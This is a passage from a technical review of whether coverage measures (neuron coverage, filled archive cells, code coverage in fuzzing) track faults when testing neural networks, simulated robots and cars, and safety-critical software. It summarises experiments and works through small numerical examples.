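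Dong and colleagues found that neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation (−0.16 to −0.29) with the CLEVER score, which measures robustness. Networks in which the standard test images activated more neurons tended to be slightly less robust. This is little evidence about test adequacy, because they ran the same test set on every network and did not compare a good test set with a poor one.

Dong and colleagues also asked whether retraining with adversarial examples that added more coverage led to a larger gain in robustness. None of the coverage criteria correlated positively with the gain, and one correlated negatively on the set of small photographs. They suggest this is because retraining may in effect produce a new network.

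Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) tried to imitate a developer who gradually improves a test set. They split the training data into parts and made random changes, such as rotation or blurring, to the images in one part. If the network misclassified a changed image and the image covered new neurons, they added it to the training data. They then did the same with the next part, so each version of the data contained the previous one and covered at least as many neurons. They retrained the original network on each version and found that the network's quality did not rise steadily with coverage.

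These networks and images were small, so the result might not have held elsewhere. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the study with a larger network and satellite images, and confirmed the result. They also added a comparison between networks retrained on misread images that covered new neurons and networks retrained on misread images that did not. Covering new neurons gave no significant advantage on any of eleven quality measures, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487, though there could be an advantage too small for the experiment to detect.

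Yang and colleagues also compared DeepHunter, the coverage-driven tool from the original study, with two attacks that use the network's gradients to choose which pixels to change. The gradient-based attacks caused significantly more misreadings. But retraining the network on images from these attacks did not repair the failures DeepHunter had found, and accuracy on those failures even fell. The same was true when DeepHunter was restricted to the kinds of change that gradient-based attacks could also make. They conclude that the two approaches uncover different defects.

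That is the best argument for coverage-driven testing to come out of the replication, because a method that finds fewer failures can still be worth running if other methods miss those failures. It is not clear that coverage explains the result, though, because none of the five methods compared made DeepHunter's random changes without coverage guidance. The changes alone may account for the difference. A separate study by Yan et al. (2020), a different team from the one whose work Yang and colleagues replicated, gives milder support for coverage. It found that criteria based on a network's structure and other kinds of criteria complement each other.

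### Neural Coverage and the 2026 review

Yuan and colleagues responded in 2023 with a new criterion, Neural Coverage. They accepted that the existing criteria were poor and blamed their design. According to Kim and colleagues, who reviewed the work in 2026, they set out eight requirements. A criterion should

- describe the continuous output of a neuron precisely, without thresholds,
- take account of correlations between neurons,
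- analyse how the outputs in a layer are distributed,
- consider where those outputs are dense or sparse,
- be able to use knowledge from the training data,
- suit the matrix calculations that graphics processors do quickly,
- be cheap to update when new tests arrive, and
- leave no settings for the tester to choose.

Neural Coverage meets these requirements by measuring how much the outputs vary, and vary together, over the test set. For a layer with m neurons,

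NLC = (1/m²) × sum over all pairs i, j of |cov(i, j)|,

where cov(i, j) is the covariance of the outputs of neurons i and j, and cov(i, i) is the variance of neuron i. The values for all layers are then added up. If a layer has two neurons with variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of −1, its value is (4 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.75. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, the new criterion outperformed the older ones.

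Dropping the thresholds meant that adding tests can lower the value and that the patched version depends on the order of the tests, as described earlier. Kim and colleagues also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every case, so a criterion meant to reflect all the layers mostly reflects the last one.

Kim and colleagues also challenged how Yuan and colleagues had evaluated the criterion. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that certain test sets were better than others and checked whether the criterion ranked them accordingly. For example, they assumed that the ordinary test images should score higher than a smaller set of images with adversarial changes, because those changes were too weak to alter the network's answer and so caused no errors. Kim and colleagues tested this assumption with 101 mutants, versions of a network with deliberately planted mistakes.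 The ordinary images exposed 44 of them and the altered images 46. This contradicts the idea that the altered images are plainly worse, though a difference of two mutants doesn't show that they are better. The altered images lie near the borders between classes, where a small fault in the network is more likely to change the answer.

Kim and colleagues conclude more generally that a test set's coverage is different from its ability to reveal faults. A set of only extreme cases may reveal many faults while covering little, and a broad set of ordinary cases may cover a great deal without causing an error. Most of the earlier studies also counted only adversarial examples as faults, which limits what they can prove. Kim and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge coverage criteria by how well they respond to a variety of real or planted faults.

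They do not propose giving up on coverage, and research on it continues. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025), for example, studies how four kinds of coverage vary with a network's depth and configuration.

### From neurons to cells

Neuron coverage and archive coverage both depend on arbitrary boundaries. In one of the digit networks that Harel-Canada and colleagues used, the original test images covered 96% of the neurons at a threshold of 0, 61% at 0.2, 15% at 0.5 and 4% at 0.75. An archive's percentage depends instead on how finely someone divides each axis. Merging the "fast" and "very fast" rows of the toy lander grid leaves 18 filled cells out of 20, so coverage rises from 80% to 90% with no new tests.

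A search can also cover neurons or fill an archive without testing the system hard. Starting from nine digits, DeepXplore took about seven seconds to cover every neuron outside the fully connected layers, which Pei and colleagues excluded because some neurons there are very hard to activate. The threshold was apparently 0, so this result isn't comparable with the 57.7% for the full test set. MAP-Elites stores any valid test that lands in an empty cell, even if the resulting behaviour is harmless.

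An archive is harder to fill in one respect, because each test occupies only one cell, whereas a single image can activate thousands of neurons. Filling all 2,500 cells of the lander grid would take at least 2,500 tests. But those tests need not be demanding, and a coarse partition needs very few. Kim and colleagues used a method proposed by Zohdinasab and colleagues to sort the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, into 40 clusters. Forty photographs, one from each cluster, then gave the same coverage as the full set of 10,000.

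The drift towards eights could also recur with an archive. A search could fill a grid of boldness and rotation with nothing but eights and still get the maximum score, because the grid doesn't record which digit each cell holds. An archive prevents this kind of skew only along its own axes. Testers of ordinary code see the same problem with tools that generate tests to raise coverage.

Plain neuron coverage has the same three formal properties as visited coverage on a fixed grid, and neither measure is defined in terms of faults. Those properties did not make neuron coverage a good guide to faults, so they can't establish that filled cells are a good guide either. Only experiments can establish that, such as those in which Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared neuron coverage with the diversity of the inputs.

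The objection that Li and colleagues raised against the early neuron coverage results also applies to DeepHyperion. Its search rewards both new cells and severe behaviour, so either reward could be responsible for the failures it finds. Separating their effects would require running the same search for severe behaviour with and without the reward for new cells, like the comparison made for DeepXplore's coverage term. In the car tests, DeepJanus often found as many failing cells as DeepHyperion-CS while filling fewer cells overall, which hints that filling more cells may not lead to more failing ones.

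Other criticisms of neuron coverage don't apply to archives, because a cell describes an input or a behaviour, not the inside of the network. Harel-Canada and colleagues doubt that neurons are the right units, and point to a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars. A cell for thin, left-leaning digits isn't ambiguous in this way.

The weak and negative correlations also don't count directly against archives, because they mostly concern small changes to pixels, which a grid of boldness and rotation was never meant to distinguish. However, an adversarial copy of a digit has almost the same boldness and rotation as the original, so it will usually fall in the same cell. If adversarial examples are as widespread as Li and colleagues report, many cells whose stored digit the network reads correctly also contain digits it would misread.

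The tester can also choose axes known to be connected with failure, which is hardly possible with neurons. Fast touchdowns are more dangerous than slow ones for physical reasons, and all six failures in the toy lander grid are at medium speed or above. A tester who sees that the fast rows are half empty has a good reason to keep testing, but that reason comes from knowledge about landings, not from the count. A grid with the same number of cells but less relevant axes would produce a percentage that looks just as informative.

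## Do test sets that fill more cells find more faults?

The most direct way to find out is to plant faults in a system, fill the cells to different degrees and count the faults the tests reveal. Heather Hawkins and Rob Alexander did this in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* and found that situation coverage had only a very slight advantage over random testing.

### Seven planted faults

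In Hawkins and Alexander's simulation, a car has to find a target on a small road network with junctions, dead ends, parked cars and moving traffic. A run fails if the car hits something, leaves the road or crosses into the other lane without good reason. They described each map by three distances: from the target to the junction before it, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the car's starting point to the target. They divided each distance into six levels, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells.

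They then planted seven faults in the car's software. One halved the resolution at which the car looks for road markings. Another made the car look for obstacles only in its current direction while overtaking, and not in the direction it was about to take. They simulated each map seven times, with a different fault switched on each time.

The coverage-guided method generated random maps, worked out which cell each belonged to, and simulated a map only if its cell was still empty. After 20,000 candidate maps, it had filled about 170 cells, or 80%. The random method had the same computing time and simulated every map it generated. It simulated more maps, 218 on average, but filled only about 78 cells, or 36%.

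Despite this large difference in coverage, both methods found all seven faults. Individual guided maps did slightly better, revealing an average of 5.05 faults, compared with 4.50 for random maps. About 27% of the guided maps revealed all seven, compared with 20% of the random ones. Guidance raised the share of runs that found each fault by only 3 to 6 percentage points for five of the faults, but by 16 points for the two that affect overtaking. Hawkins and Alexander think this is because the car is more likely to overtake on a long journey, and one of the three axes forced the guided method to include long journeys.

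A second experiment varied the amount of effort given to the guided method, so that coverage ranged from 38% to 68%, and measured the share of runs that found a fault. Coverage accounted for only 17% of the variation in that share (r² = 0.17).

Hawkins and Alexander had hoped for a better result, and they offer two explanations. The first is that the faults were too easy to find. They planted twenty but used only seven, which were relatively easy to trigger. A random map revealed a fault of average difficulty 64% of the time (4.50 out of 7), so five independent random maps would miss such a fault less than 1% of the time, and the random method ran 218 maps. The second is that the car was unreliable, with accidents in around a third of runs even when no planted fault was switched on. A fault counted as found if its code ran and an accident happened in the same run, even if the fault didn't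 cause the accident.

These are good reasons not to treat the experiment as a refutation. If two methods both find every fault, the experiment can't show which is better, and false detections weaken any correlation. But the result doesn't support the criterion either. A broad test set should help most with faults that need an unusual combination of circumstances, and the experiment had none of those. Hawkins and Alexander expect coverage to do better with a more mature car and harder faults, but this is a conjecture. They also concede that they chose the three distances mainly for ease of implementation, and that many very different maps share the same distances.

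### More cells, more tests

Every map that the guided method simulated filled exactly one new cell, so the number of filled cells equalled the number of tests. A set with 38% coverage contained about 82 maps, and a set with 68% coverage contained about 147. If the larger set finds more faults in total, it is impossible to tell whether the cause is the variety of the maps or just their number. Hawkins and Alexander reduced this problem in their second experiment by measuring the share of runs that found a fault, which doesn't automatically rise with the number of tests.

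Every archive keeps one test per filled cell, so an archive with more filled cells is also a larger test set. Larger test sets usually find more faults, whatever the tests are. The toy example below has nine test sets of three sizes.

| Tests in each set | Set A | Set B | Set C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 12 cells, 2 faults | 14 cells, 3 faults | 16 cells, 2 faults |
| 40 | 22 cells, 5 faults | 24 cells, 4 faults | 26 cells, 5 faults |
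| 80 | 34 cells, 7 faults | 36 cells, 8 faults | 38 cells, 7 faults |

Across all nine sets, the correlation between filled cells and faults is 0.96, but within any one row it is exactly zero, because the sets with the fewest and the most filled cells find the same number of faults. Once the number of tests is known, the number of filled cells therefore doesn't help predict the number of faults.

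Researchers who study ordinary programs know this problem well. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl capped the number of tests when they compared coverage criteria in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, because a larger set may reveal more failures through its size alone. They cite Inozemtseva and Holmes's 2014 paper on code coverage, *Coverage is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They also report that studies of real programs have found only weak support for the hypothesis that test sets with higher coverage find more faults.

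To find out whether filled cells themselves matter, we need to compare test sets of the same size. If filled cells tracked faults only because fuller archives contain more tests, a rule such as "run 5,000 tests" would be just as good and would need no grid. But fixing the size leaves out a real benefit of a coverage target, which is that it makes testers write more tests and so find more faults. Random test sets of equal size also tend to fill similar numbers of cells, which makes a correlation with faults harder to detect.

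### The same 5,000 tests on three tasks

Mazouni and colleagues gave every method the same budget of 5,000 tests. Besides the lunar lander, they tested a two-legged robot that walks across a course of pits, steps and stumps (Bipedal Walker) and a taxi that picks up a passenger in a small grid world and drops them off (Taxi). The walker fails if its body hits the ground. The taxi fails if it drives into a wall or does something illegal, such as dropping off a passenger who isn't on board. The researchers sorted the walker's runs into cells by its distance from the goal and the angle of its body, both averaged over the run. They sorted the taxi's runs by how many actions it took to pick up the passenger and how many more to drop them off.

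The table compares MAP-Elites with random testing. "Failing inputs" are the distinct test cases that caused a failure.

| Task | Filled cells | Failing inputs | Failing cells | Spread of the final states after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lunar Lander | 14% more | up to 206% more | 189% more | up to 30% lower |
| Bipedal Walker | about 8% more | 30% more | no significant difference | no clear difference |
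| Taxi | 7% more | up to 12% more | no significant difference | higher, but unstable |

MAP-Elites filled more cells and found more failing inputs than random testing in all three tasks. On the walker and the taxi, however, it did not find significantly more failing cells, so as far as the grid could show, it found more failures but not a wider range of them.

Mazouni and colleagues also tried Novelty Search, a related algorithm that looks for new behaviour and ignores severity. On the lander, it filled up to 20% more cells than random testing, slightly more than MAP-Elites did. It also found 152% more failing inputs and 138% more failing cells than random testing, but MAP-Elites had a larger lead on both measures. On the taxi, Novelty Search filled about as many cells as random testing but found 23% fewer failing inputs. Its results varied a lot from run to run, so the exact figures deserve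 little weight. Still, a tester who compared the two algorithms on the lander by counting filled cells would have chosen Novelty Search, which found fewer failures than MAP-Elites.

Mazouni and colleagues also repeated the walker experiment with four different descriptors, each a pair of features used as the axes. With every pair, every method filled close to the same number of cells as random testing, though MAP-Elites filled about 8% more with two of them. The number of failing inputs varied much more. Novelty Search found 90% more than random testing with one pair and about 20% fewer with another, while MAP-Elites found 11.5% to 30% more. Other researchers had designed all of these features by hand for this particular robot, so each pair was a reasonable choice. The number of filled cells was almost no help in predicting which pair would lead the search to more failures.

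The number of failures found may also help explain why the lander's failed landings ended in more similar states, alongside the repeated crashes into the same edge of the terrain. Mazouni and colleagues measured spread as the average distance from each final state to its three nearest neighbours, and MAP-Elites found up to three times as many failures as random testing. Adding points to the same region brings them closer together on average. If the failures were scattered evenly over a flat area, tripling their number would shorten these distances by about 42% (1 − 1/√3), even though they covered the same region. The effect is smaller for the lander because its final state consists of more than two measurements, but it could explain part of the 30%.

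So the lander failures may have been as varied in their final states as those found by random testing. But there is no sign that they were more varied, even though a tester would expect that from almost three times as many failing cells. Mazouni and colleagues did not trace the failures to defects, so nobody knows whether the additional failing cells revealed any new ones.

### Failures in crowded and empty cells

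Byun and colleagues built a much larger grid for images. They trained a neural network to compress each image into seven numbers and divided the range of each number into five intervals, each holding an equal share of the training images. This gives 5⁷ = 78,125 cells. A finer version with six intervals has 279,936. They went through a large pool of test images in random order and kept an image only if it fell into an empty cell, up to 10,000 images. For three networks on each of three tasks, they then compared the share of the kept images that caused a failure with the share in a random selection.

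| Task | Failures in a random selection | Failures with one image per cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 11.0–11.5% | 7.1–7.7% |
| Small photographs | about 11% | 11.2–11.7% |
| Steering a car | 16.0–17.4% | 30.9–65.0% |

Filling cells was worse than random selection on digits, no better on photographs, and roughly two to four times as good on steering. Part of the explanation is that filling cells takes at most one image from each cell, whereas random selection takes most of its images from crowded cells. Filling cells should therefore find more failures than random selection if failures are more common in sparse cells, and fewer if they are more common in crowded ones.

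In the steering task, the test images came from different circumstances than the training images, and Byun and colleagues note that criteria which reward novelty relative to the training data did well. With digits, failures were apparently more common in the crowded cells. The overtaking faults in Hawkins and Alexander's car fit the same pattern as the steering task, because they mostly appeared on long journeys, which were uncommon among the random maps. A tester who fills a grid in effect assumes that the system fails on unusual inputs. That assumption is often reasonable, but the share of filled cells doesn't show whether it is correct.

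Byun and colleagues also tried choosing the images the network was least certain about, without using a grid. This found more failures than filling cells did for all nine networks. When each uncertain image also had to fill a new cell, the share of failures fell.

All of these figures count failures. Byun and colleagues say the number of faults in a neural network can't be measured directly, so they used retraining as an indirect test, as some of the neuron coverage studies had done. They retrained each network on 1,000 selected images and checked how well it then performed on other images. On digits and photographs, choosing images by cell instead of at random raised or lowered the accuracy after retraining by at most half a percentage point. On steering, the error was the same or slightly lower. The most telling case is the network with the highest share of failures. Filling cells raised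 that share from 17.4% to as much as 65.0%, but the error after retraining was 0.039 with either kind of selection. The additional failures may have had much the same causes as the ones that random selection found, or retraining may not be sensitive enough to show the difference.

### A map of driving scenarios

Coverage has also been proposed as a measure of adequacy for tests of self-driving cars. Neelofar and Aleti (2022), in *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features*, start with simulated scenarios whose outcomes they already know. They select the features that best separate safe scenarios from unsafe ones, such as speeds, distances or the number of turns. They then place all the scenarios on a flat map, with the safe ones towards one end and the unsafe ones towards the other. Around this they draw a boundary that is meant to enclose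 every scenario that could realistically occur. If two features always rise together, for example, the boundary leaves out combinations in which one is high and the other low. Coverage is

coverage = (area occupied by the tests) / (area inside the boundary) × 100.

Neelofar and Aleti (2024), in *Towards Reliable AI*, examined whether this percentage tracks bugs. A bug in this study is a failing scenario, in which the car collides with something, comes too close to an obstacle or leaves its lane. They used two collections of simulated tests, 28,964 scenarios for the driving software Baidu Apollo and 5,639 scenarios for keeping a car in its lane. From these they drew 30 samples of 2,500 scenarios each, so the size of the test set can't explain the results. They set the share of failing scenarios in each sample in advance, from 5% to 75%.

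Coverage had a moderate but not statistically significant positive correlation with the number of failing scenarios, while the occupied area had only a very low correlation. Coverage is the occupied area divided by the area inside the boundary, so both measures would have ranked the samples identically if the boundary had been the same for every sample. The boundary must therefore have differed between samples, which means that the coverage percentages were not on a common scale.

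A third measure, the area of the region in which failing scenarios outnumber safe ones, did much better. It had a very high and significant correlation with the number of failing scenarios in both collections, and Neelofar and Aleti recommend it as an adequacy measure. But the way they drew the samples makes a high correlation almost inevitable. A sample with 5% failures contains 125 failing scenarios and one with 75% contains 1,875. Replacing safe scenarios with failing ones will usually enlarge the region, whatever caused the failures. The result is much like finding that failure coverage rises with the number of failures, and it does not show whether visited coverage tracks faults.

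### Counting faults by grouping misread images

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, made a more serious attempt to count faults in image classifiers. They collected all the images that a classifier had misread in the training and test data. They described each image by 512 visual features from a separate network trained on millions of photographs, along with the correct label and the classifier's wrong answer. An algorithm grouped similar misread images into clusters, and each cluster counted as one fault, so thousands of trousers misread as dresses might count as a single fault. The six classifiers had between 85 and 187 faults each by this count.

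To check whether the clusters were more than a convenient grouping, they retrained two of the classifiers on the original training data plus 85% of the images from one cluster, then tested them on the other 15% and on the remaining clusters. They did this for each of the ten largest clusters of each classifier.

| Classifier | Correct on the rest of the same cluster | Correct on other clusters |
| --- | --- | --- |
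| 12-layer network | 66.6% | 27.7% |
| ResNet20 | 69.0% | 29.8% |

The original classifiers had misclassified all of these images. Retraining on part of a cluster corrected about two thirds of the errors in the rest of it, so the errors in a cluster seem to share a cause. It also corrected more than a quarter of the errors in other clusters, so the clusters are not entirely separate faults. The number of clusters is still a much better count of faults than the number of misclassified images.

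Aghababaeyan and colleagues then drew 60 random test sets for each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and compared the number of faults in a set with the diversity of its images. Their best measure of diversity has no cells. If V is a table with one row of features for each image in the set S, geometric diversity is the determinant

G(S) = det(V Vᵀ),

which is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. Take two images with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1). They have nothing in common, and G is 1. If the second image has the features (0.8, 0.6) instead, it is more like the first, and G falls to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. For two identical images, G is 0.

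Geometric diversity had a positive and significant correlation with the number of faults in all 30 comparisons, which covered six classifiers and five test set sizes. The correlations were not strong. For one of the digit classifiers, they ranged from 0.26 to 0.37. Test set size can't explain them, because each comparison involved only sets of the same size. By contrast, only 18 of 210 correlations between faults and various forms of neuron coverage were positive and significant. These results are the best evidence so far that a varied set of inputs reveals more faults than a uniform one.

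This result does not show that filled cells would do the same, and one of the study's checks suggests that they might not. Aghababaeyan and colleagues worried that their result could be an artefact, because they had used the same visual features to measure diversity and to group the misread images. A test set that spreads across many groups of images in general might reach many groups of misread images for that reason alone. They therefore clustered all the test data, including the images the classifier read correctly, and counted how many clusters each test set reached. This count is close to visited coverage, with clusters in place of cells.

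Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared the number of regions reached with the number of faults for two classifiers and four sizes. The eight correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.17. The lowest was significant, but none of the positive ones was. The same 60 test sets had shown a link between geometric diversity and faults. They welcomed the lack of a significant positive correlation because it removed their worry about their main result, but it counts against using filled cells as an adequacy criterion.

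Eight comparisons on two small classifiers can't settle the question. With 60 test sets, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be significant, so the comparisons could have missed a weaker link. The clusters also differ from grid cells because they follow natural groupings in the data rather than axes a tester has chosen. Still, the contrast with geometric diversity makes sense, because geometric diversity accounts for the distance between regions and the variety within them, which a count of regions ignores.

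However, geometric diversity is not ready to replace the count of filled cells as an adequacy criterion. Adding a near-copy of an image to a test set lowers the set's geometric diversity, and adding an exact copy reduces it to zero, even though the larger set can reveal every fault that the smaller one did. Geometric diversity also has no natural maximum for a tester to aim for. Aghababaeyan and colleagues removed duplicates before calculating it and compared only sets of equal size, where neither problem matters much.

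## What happens when the search is rewarded for filling cells

Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew their test sets at random, so the number of regions a set reached was only a by-product. A quality-diversity search changes its tests to reach new cells, which can break any link between filled cells and faults.

Suppose several people write tests for the lunar lander by hand. The careful ones think of more situations, so their tests fill more cells and also find more faults. The cell counts are then a fair guide to who was careful. If each person is then given a program that adjusts the starting force until the result falls in an empty cell, all the counts go up even though nobody has thought of more situations, and the counts no longer indicate who was careful. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim for it.

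MAP-Elites accepts a test that lands in an empty cell even if the behaviour it produces is harmless. Visited coverage rises only when a test lands in an empty cell, so high coverage partly reflects this acceptance rule.

### Tests generated to cover code

Researchers have measured how much this matters in ordinary software. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (2015), Gay, Staats and colleagues used seven safety-critical systems: four pieces of aircraft software, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of a drug infusion pump. They made up to 250 versions of each system, with one planted fault per version.

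The researchers produced tests with high code coverage in two ways. They made "directed" sets with a model checker, a program that works out an input to satisfy each coverage requirement. For "filtered" sets, they started with 1,000 random tests and kept a test only if it satisfied a requirement that no earlier one had. They thinned out the directed sets by the same rule. Coverage therefore guided the creation of the directed tests, but only the selection of the filtered ones. They compared each set with purely random tests of the same total length.

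The table shows the median share of planted faults found when the tester checks only the system's outputs. The criterion is MC/DC, a strict form of code coverage often required for aircraft software.

| System | Directed | Random, same size | Filtered | Random, same size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8% | 93.4% | 89.7% | 87.7% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 76.6% |
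| Cockpit display 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% | 34.7% | 34.3% |
| Cockpit display 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% | 90.9% | 88.1% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Pump, infusion manager | 31.6% | 11.3% | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| Pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% | 15.0% | 14.6% |

On the four aircraft systems, the directed sets found fewer faults than random tests did, while the filtered sets found slightly more, though the gain on the first cockpit display could be chance. Both kinds of set had at least 93% coverage on these systems. For vertical flight guidance, the directed sets found 59.3% of the faults and the filtered sets found 81.9%, with almost the same coverage. The directed and filtered sets differed in size, but that explains little of the gap, because random sets of the same two sizes differed by less than six percentage points in the faults they found.

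Gay and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model checker satisfies a requirement, and write that how tests are generated "matters more than what is being maximized." The model checker's tests tend to be very short, and they change a few inputs while leaving the others at zero or false. Such a test may run the faulty code but end before the wrong value affects any output. The random tests lasted up to ten steps and varied every input.

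The other three systems show when a coverage target helps. Much of the docking software becomes active only after a specific sequence of events, which random tests almost never produce. The random tests met about half of the coverage requirements and found 2% of the faults. The directed tests reached 92% coverage and found 23.3% of the faults, so they still missed most of them. A search that rewards new cells could help in the same way if some behaviours are hard to reach by chance.

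The study also used an early version of the pump's infusion manager, which had seven real faults. Only 1.8% of the directed MC/DC tests failed on it, compared with 27.3% of the random ones. Gay and colleagues had to count failing tests here because they couldn't tell which fault had caused which failure. Most of the real faults were omissions. For example, the software had no way to handle simultaneous requests to start and cancel an infusion. Code coverage can't require a test of code that nobody wrote, which is the same problem as with the delivery robot that had no plan for snow.

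Directed tests did better when they targeted a stricter criterion, Observable MC/DC, which also requires the effect of each tested condition to reach an output. They then found more planted faults than random tests on all seven systems. On vertical flight guidance, they found 97.5% of the planted faults, compared with 77.4% for random tests. Much of the harm therefore came from a criterion that allowed undemanding tests, and testers can choose a stricter one. But the stricter criterion didn't help with every real fault. In the faulty version of the pump's alarm software, 40.4% of the directed tests failed, compared with 94.4% of the random ones, mostly because of a single fault at start-up.

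### Coverage in fuzzing

Fuzzing is the strongest counterargument to these results. A fuzzer feeds altered inputs to a program to try to crash it. Most modern fuzzers keep an altered input if it triggers code that no earlier input has triggered, then alter it again. This is close to what MAP-Elites does with empty cells, and it works well enough that industry runs fuzzers on more than 100,000 machines.

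Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with twenty runs of 23 hours for each combination. They reduced 341,595 bug reports to 235 distinct bugs, so they came much closer to counting faults than most studies of neural networks have. The average rank correlation between code coverage and bugs found was 0.91. But when they ranked the ten fuzzers on each program by coverage and by bugs found, the two rankings had a correlation of only about 0.50. When two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one with higher coverage found fewer bugs on 11% of the programs.

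One correlation is much higher than the other because it was measured over time as the fuzzers ran. Both counts can only go up during a run, so a high correlation was almost certain. Ranking the fuzzers at the same moment removes the effect of time, much as comparing test sets of equal size removes the effect of size.

Böhme later returned to the question with Madadi, Lee and others in *In Bugs We Trust?* (2026). They suspected that bug counts were unreliable because bugs are rare, and that this was a bigger problem than coverage. To test this, they repeatedly split a collection of test programs into random halves, ranked the same fuzzers on each half and compared the rankings. They did this with FuzzBench, whose programs already contained the bugs, and with Magma, where researchers had put 138 known bugs back into newer versions of programs.

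| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | Correlation, FuzzBench | Correlation, Magma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By coverage | By coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| By bugs | By bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| By coverage | By bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage on one half of the programs predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than bug counts did. On Magma, the two predicted it about equally well. Some of the disagreement in the 2022 study was therefore probably chance variation in the bug counts. Unreliable fault counts may also partly explain the weak correlations between cells and faults, which helps the case for archives.

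However, these results compare tools across many programs and don't show whether any one program has been tested enough. Coverage can be a good guide for the search but a poor signal for when to stop. Within the first 15 minutes of the 2022 experiments, the fuzzers had reached most of the code they would ever reach, but they kept finding bugs for hours afterwards. Böhme and colleagues note that a fuzzer may continue to find bugs even after coverage has stopped rising.

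Running code is also more closely tied to finding bugs than filling cells is to finding faults. A fuzzer can't trigger a bug in code it never runs. But tests can miss a cell and still reveal the weakness in the lander's policy that causes crashes there, because the same weakness may cause crashes in many other cells.

### Filling cells without testing more

Feldt and Poulding (2017), in *Searching for test data with feature diversity*, tried to fill as many cells as possible. They generated arithmetic expressions as inputs for a calculator and sorted them by length (3 to 50 characters) and number of digits (2 to 25), which gives 1,152 cells. They were comparing ways of generating varied inputs, so they did not test an actual calculator. A long run of their best search filled 651 cells, or 56.5%.

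At least 276 cells are impossible to fill, because every expression needs an operator and so has fewer digits than characters. The search therefore filled at least 74% of the possible cells, but neither percentage depends on whether the calculator works correctly.

The toy example below uses a smaller grid of the same kind. It has 49 cells, one for each combination of length (3 to 9) and number of digits (2 to 8). The calculator has three faults. It crashes when dividing by zero, ignores brackets, and works out repeated divisions from right to left. A tester writes the first five tests by hand. A search then makes five more by adding ones to 1+1, and keeps a test only if it fills an empty cell.

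| Test | Source | Length | Digits | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1+1 | Tester | 3 | 2 | Correct |
| 80/0 | Tester | 4 | 3 | Crash |
| 6×7+2 | Tester | 5 | 3 | Correct |
| 9−(4−2) | Tester | 7 | 3 | 3 instead of 7 |
| 12+3−45 | Tester | 7 | 5 | Correct |
| 11+11 | Search | 5 | 4 | Correct |
| 111+11 | Search | 6 | 5 | Correct |
| 111+111 | Search | 7 | 6 | Correct |
| 1111+111 | Search | 8 | 7 | Correct |
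| 1111+1111 | Search | 9 | 8 | Correct |

Coverage doubles from 5 cells to 10, or from about 10% to 20%, but the number of faults found stays at two. The search has changed the tests' length and number of digits, but nothing else that affects how the calculator handles them. The test 8/4/2 would reveal the third fault, because the calculator would answer 4 instead of 1. That test has five characters and three digits, so it belongs in the cell that 6×7+2 has filled from the start, and the search gets no reward for trying another test there.

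A search can also fill cells easily with extreme inputs, since the edges of a grid are often the last places left empty. Fontaine and Nikolaidis warn that the most damaging scenarios for their robot arm are easy to find but unlikely to happen, such as a user who constantly pushes the joystick the wrong way. One of their descriptors was an estimate of how rationally the user steers. It has no natural upper limit, so they capped it at 1,000, and elites piled up at that end of the grid.

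An input can become too extreme to be a valid test. If a search makes a digit so bold that nobody can read it, the classifier's answer is not a failure, but the digit may still fill the cell for very bold digits. Visited coverage should count only valid tests, so someone has to check whether each test is valid. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) is an empirical study of this problem. Gay and colleagues mention the same problem in ordinary software, where tools that pursue coverage can produce tests that make little sense for the system. Harel-Canada and colleagues saw images become less natural as neuron coverage rose.

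A test can also be unrealistic in a way that looking at the input doesn't reveal. In the robot experiment, the simulated user pushed the joystick less and less as the arm approached each point on the planned path. Fontaine and Nikolaidis found that a user who pushed as hard as possible would free the arm when it got stuck at the wrong bottle, though only by fighting the robot. The weakness was real, and they reproduced some of their scenarios on a physical robot, but the arm never reached the right bottle partly because of how they had simulated the user.

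Chance can fill cells too. Suppose the lander behaves slightly differently on each run, and a certain starting force leads to a neighbouring, still empty cell in 5% of runs. If the search runs 40 near-copies of that test, each with the same 5% chance, the probability that at least one fills the cell is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The archive then contains a test for that cell that would miss it in 95% of reruns. This kind of luck is probably one reason coverage fell so far when Flageat, Allard and colleagues reran their stored controllers.

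If the lander did touch down in that cell, the run was a real test, and a crash counts even if it doesn't happen again. But a developer can't use the stored test to check whether a repair has worked. If the variation comes from an error in measuring the landing position, the lander never reached the cell.

The usual remedy, according to Fontaine and Nikolaidis, is to run each test several times and place it in the archive by its average result. At five runs per test, 5,000 runs cover only 1,000 different tests. They also mention methods that need fewer runs, such as using information from similar tests or adding repetitions only as the archive improves. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, proposed an evaluation method and new algorithms for this kind of uncertainty, and *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) offers a general approach to the same problem.

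### Does the pressure for severity make up for this?

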